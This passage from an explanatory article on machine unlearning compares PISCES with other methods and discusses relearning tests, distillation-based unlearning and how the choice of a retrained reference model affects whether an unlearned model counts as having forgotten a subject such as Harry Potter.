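| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES barely differs from the best alternative on the first set of questions, and the margins of error overlap. Its clearest advantage is on Llama after further training, where the other methods in the table lost nearly all their effect. Even so, training on text that didn't contain the answers raised the edited model's score from 7.7% to 65.4%. Much of the knowledge must have survived the edit, either outside the selected vectors or in a form the autoencoder didn't separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that attention heads, which PISCES doesn't edit, may also store knowledge.

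The second step again requires choosing a boundary, because someone has to decide which features belong to the concept. A feature for sports in general might help a model answer questions about baseball, but removing it would also affect its answers about football. PISCES worked best when the autoencoder had a clear feature for exactly the right concept, as with golf, and worse when it didn't, as with uranium.

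A retrained model should have few parameters devoted to Harry Potter, as this target requires, but it might have features for wizards and boarding schools that a broad search would flag. Checking this would require a new autoencoder, because a different training run arranges the model's parameters differently. PISCES can also leave the model with parameters that suppress words related to Harry Potter, and there is no reason to expect those from retraining.

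### How quickly the knowledge returns

The last column of the PISCES table comes from a relearning test, which measures how much lost knowledge a model regains after further training. A rise in the score is weak evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, since any capable model can learn a new subject. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers retrained without a class scored 0% on that class, but in some cases reached 100% after further training. The researchers therefore report unlearned models' scores relative to those of the retrained models.

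Let $s_u(n)$ be the unlearned model's score after $n$ steps of further training, and $s_r(n)$ the score of a model that never had the knowledge, after the same training. The target is

$$s_u(n) \le s_r(n) + \tau$$

for every $n$, where $\tau$ allows for noise. If an unlearned model climbs from 5% to 40% while the reference climbs from 5% to 38%, there is little sign of hidden knowledge. If the reference reaches only 10%, the unlearned model evidently had a head start.

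Comparing how fast models relearn can detect differences that their answers don't show. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small models on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained a bilingual model to imitate the reference's outputs in both languages until the two models almost perfectly agreed. When they trained both models on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster than the reference. A second imitator, which started from random parameters, learned Korean at about the same rate as the reference. Experiments with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division, showed the same pattern.

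Two models can give nearly identical answers and still differ in what they retain. Lee and colleagues' method uses this difference by unlearning the material in the usual way, then training a fresh or partly randomized model to imitate the result. In its strongest form, the method matched the reference's resistance to relearning with 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which is useful when nobody can find the complete concept set. But the labeled sample and the initial unlearning method determine what the new model fails to learn.

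A model that passes one relearning test may fail another, because results vary with the data. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, found that every unlearned model regained less than the retrained reference on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces. Results also depend on the text used for further training, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that the text's form can matter more than its topic.

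In the handwritten digits example, a model that relearns more slowly than the reference meets the target but doesn't match a retrained model. It may be damaged, or its training may have made that subject harder to relearn. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats a longer delay as better. By that standard, a method could outscore retraining, just as a model that refuses everything can on benchmarks that reward wrong answers.

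### A model that never had the knowledge

Of the three targets, only the relearning target is met by a retrained model by definition, because it uses a retrained model as the standard. Applying it therefore requires training such a model or finding a substitute. *UNO* omits its relearning comparison for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because training the reference from scratch would take too many resources.

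Language models pretrained on filtered data can serve as references for a few subjects. For others, researchers can test the unlearning method on models small enough to retrain, as Lee and colleagues did with 100 million parameters, and hope that the result carries over to larger models. Relearning speeds measured on a small model can't serve directly as a standard for a large one, because the large model may learn any new subject faster.

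The test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used reduces the need for a reference. If the training text doesn't contain the answers, a model that never learned them should improve only by inferring or guessing, so a rise to 65% of the original score is hard to explain without hidden knowledge. A smaller rise would be ambiguous, because a model can infer a good deal from related text, and only a reference could show how much.

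A reference also depends on the filter applied to its training data. Lee and colleagues define theirs as a model trained without any content "directly related" to the unwanted ability. Korean documents are easy to separate from English ones, but multiplication is harder to separate from other text. The arithmetic reference still trained on educational web pages, some of which presumably contain multiplication.

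For Harry Potter, the choice of filter for the reference model's training data could change whether an unlearned model counts as having forgotten. If the filter removed the novels but kept encyclopedia articles and fan sites, the reference would already have learned much of the plot and could learn the rest quickly. If it removed all of this material, the reference would have to learn the whole plot from scratch. An unlearned model could relearn more slowly than the first reference and much faster than the second, so it would count as having forgotten Harry Potter when compared with the first but not with the second.
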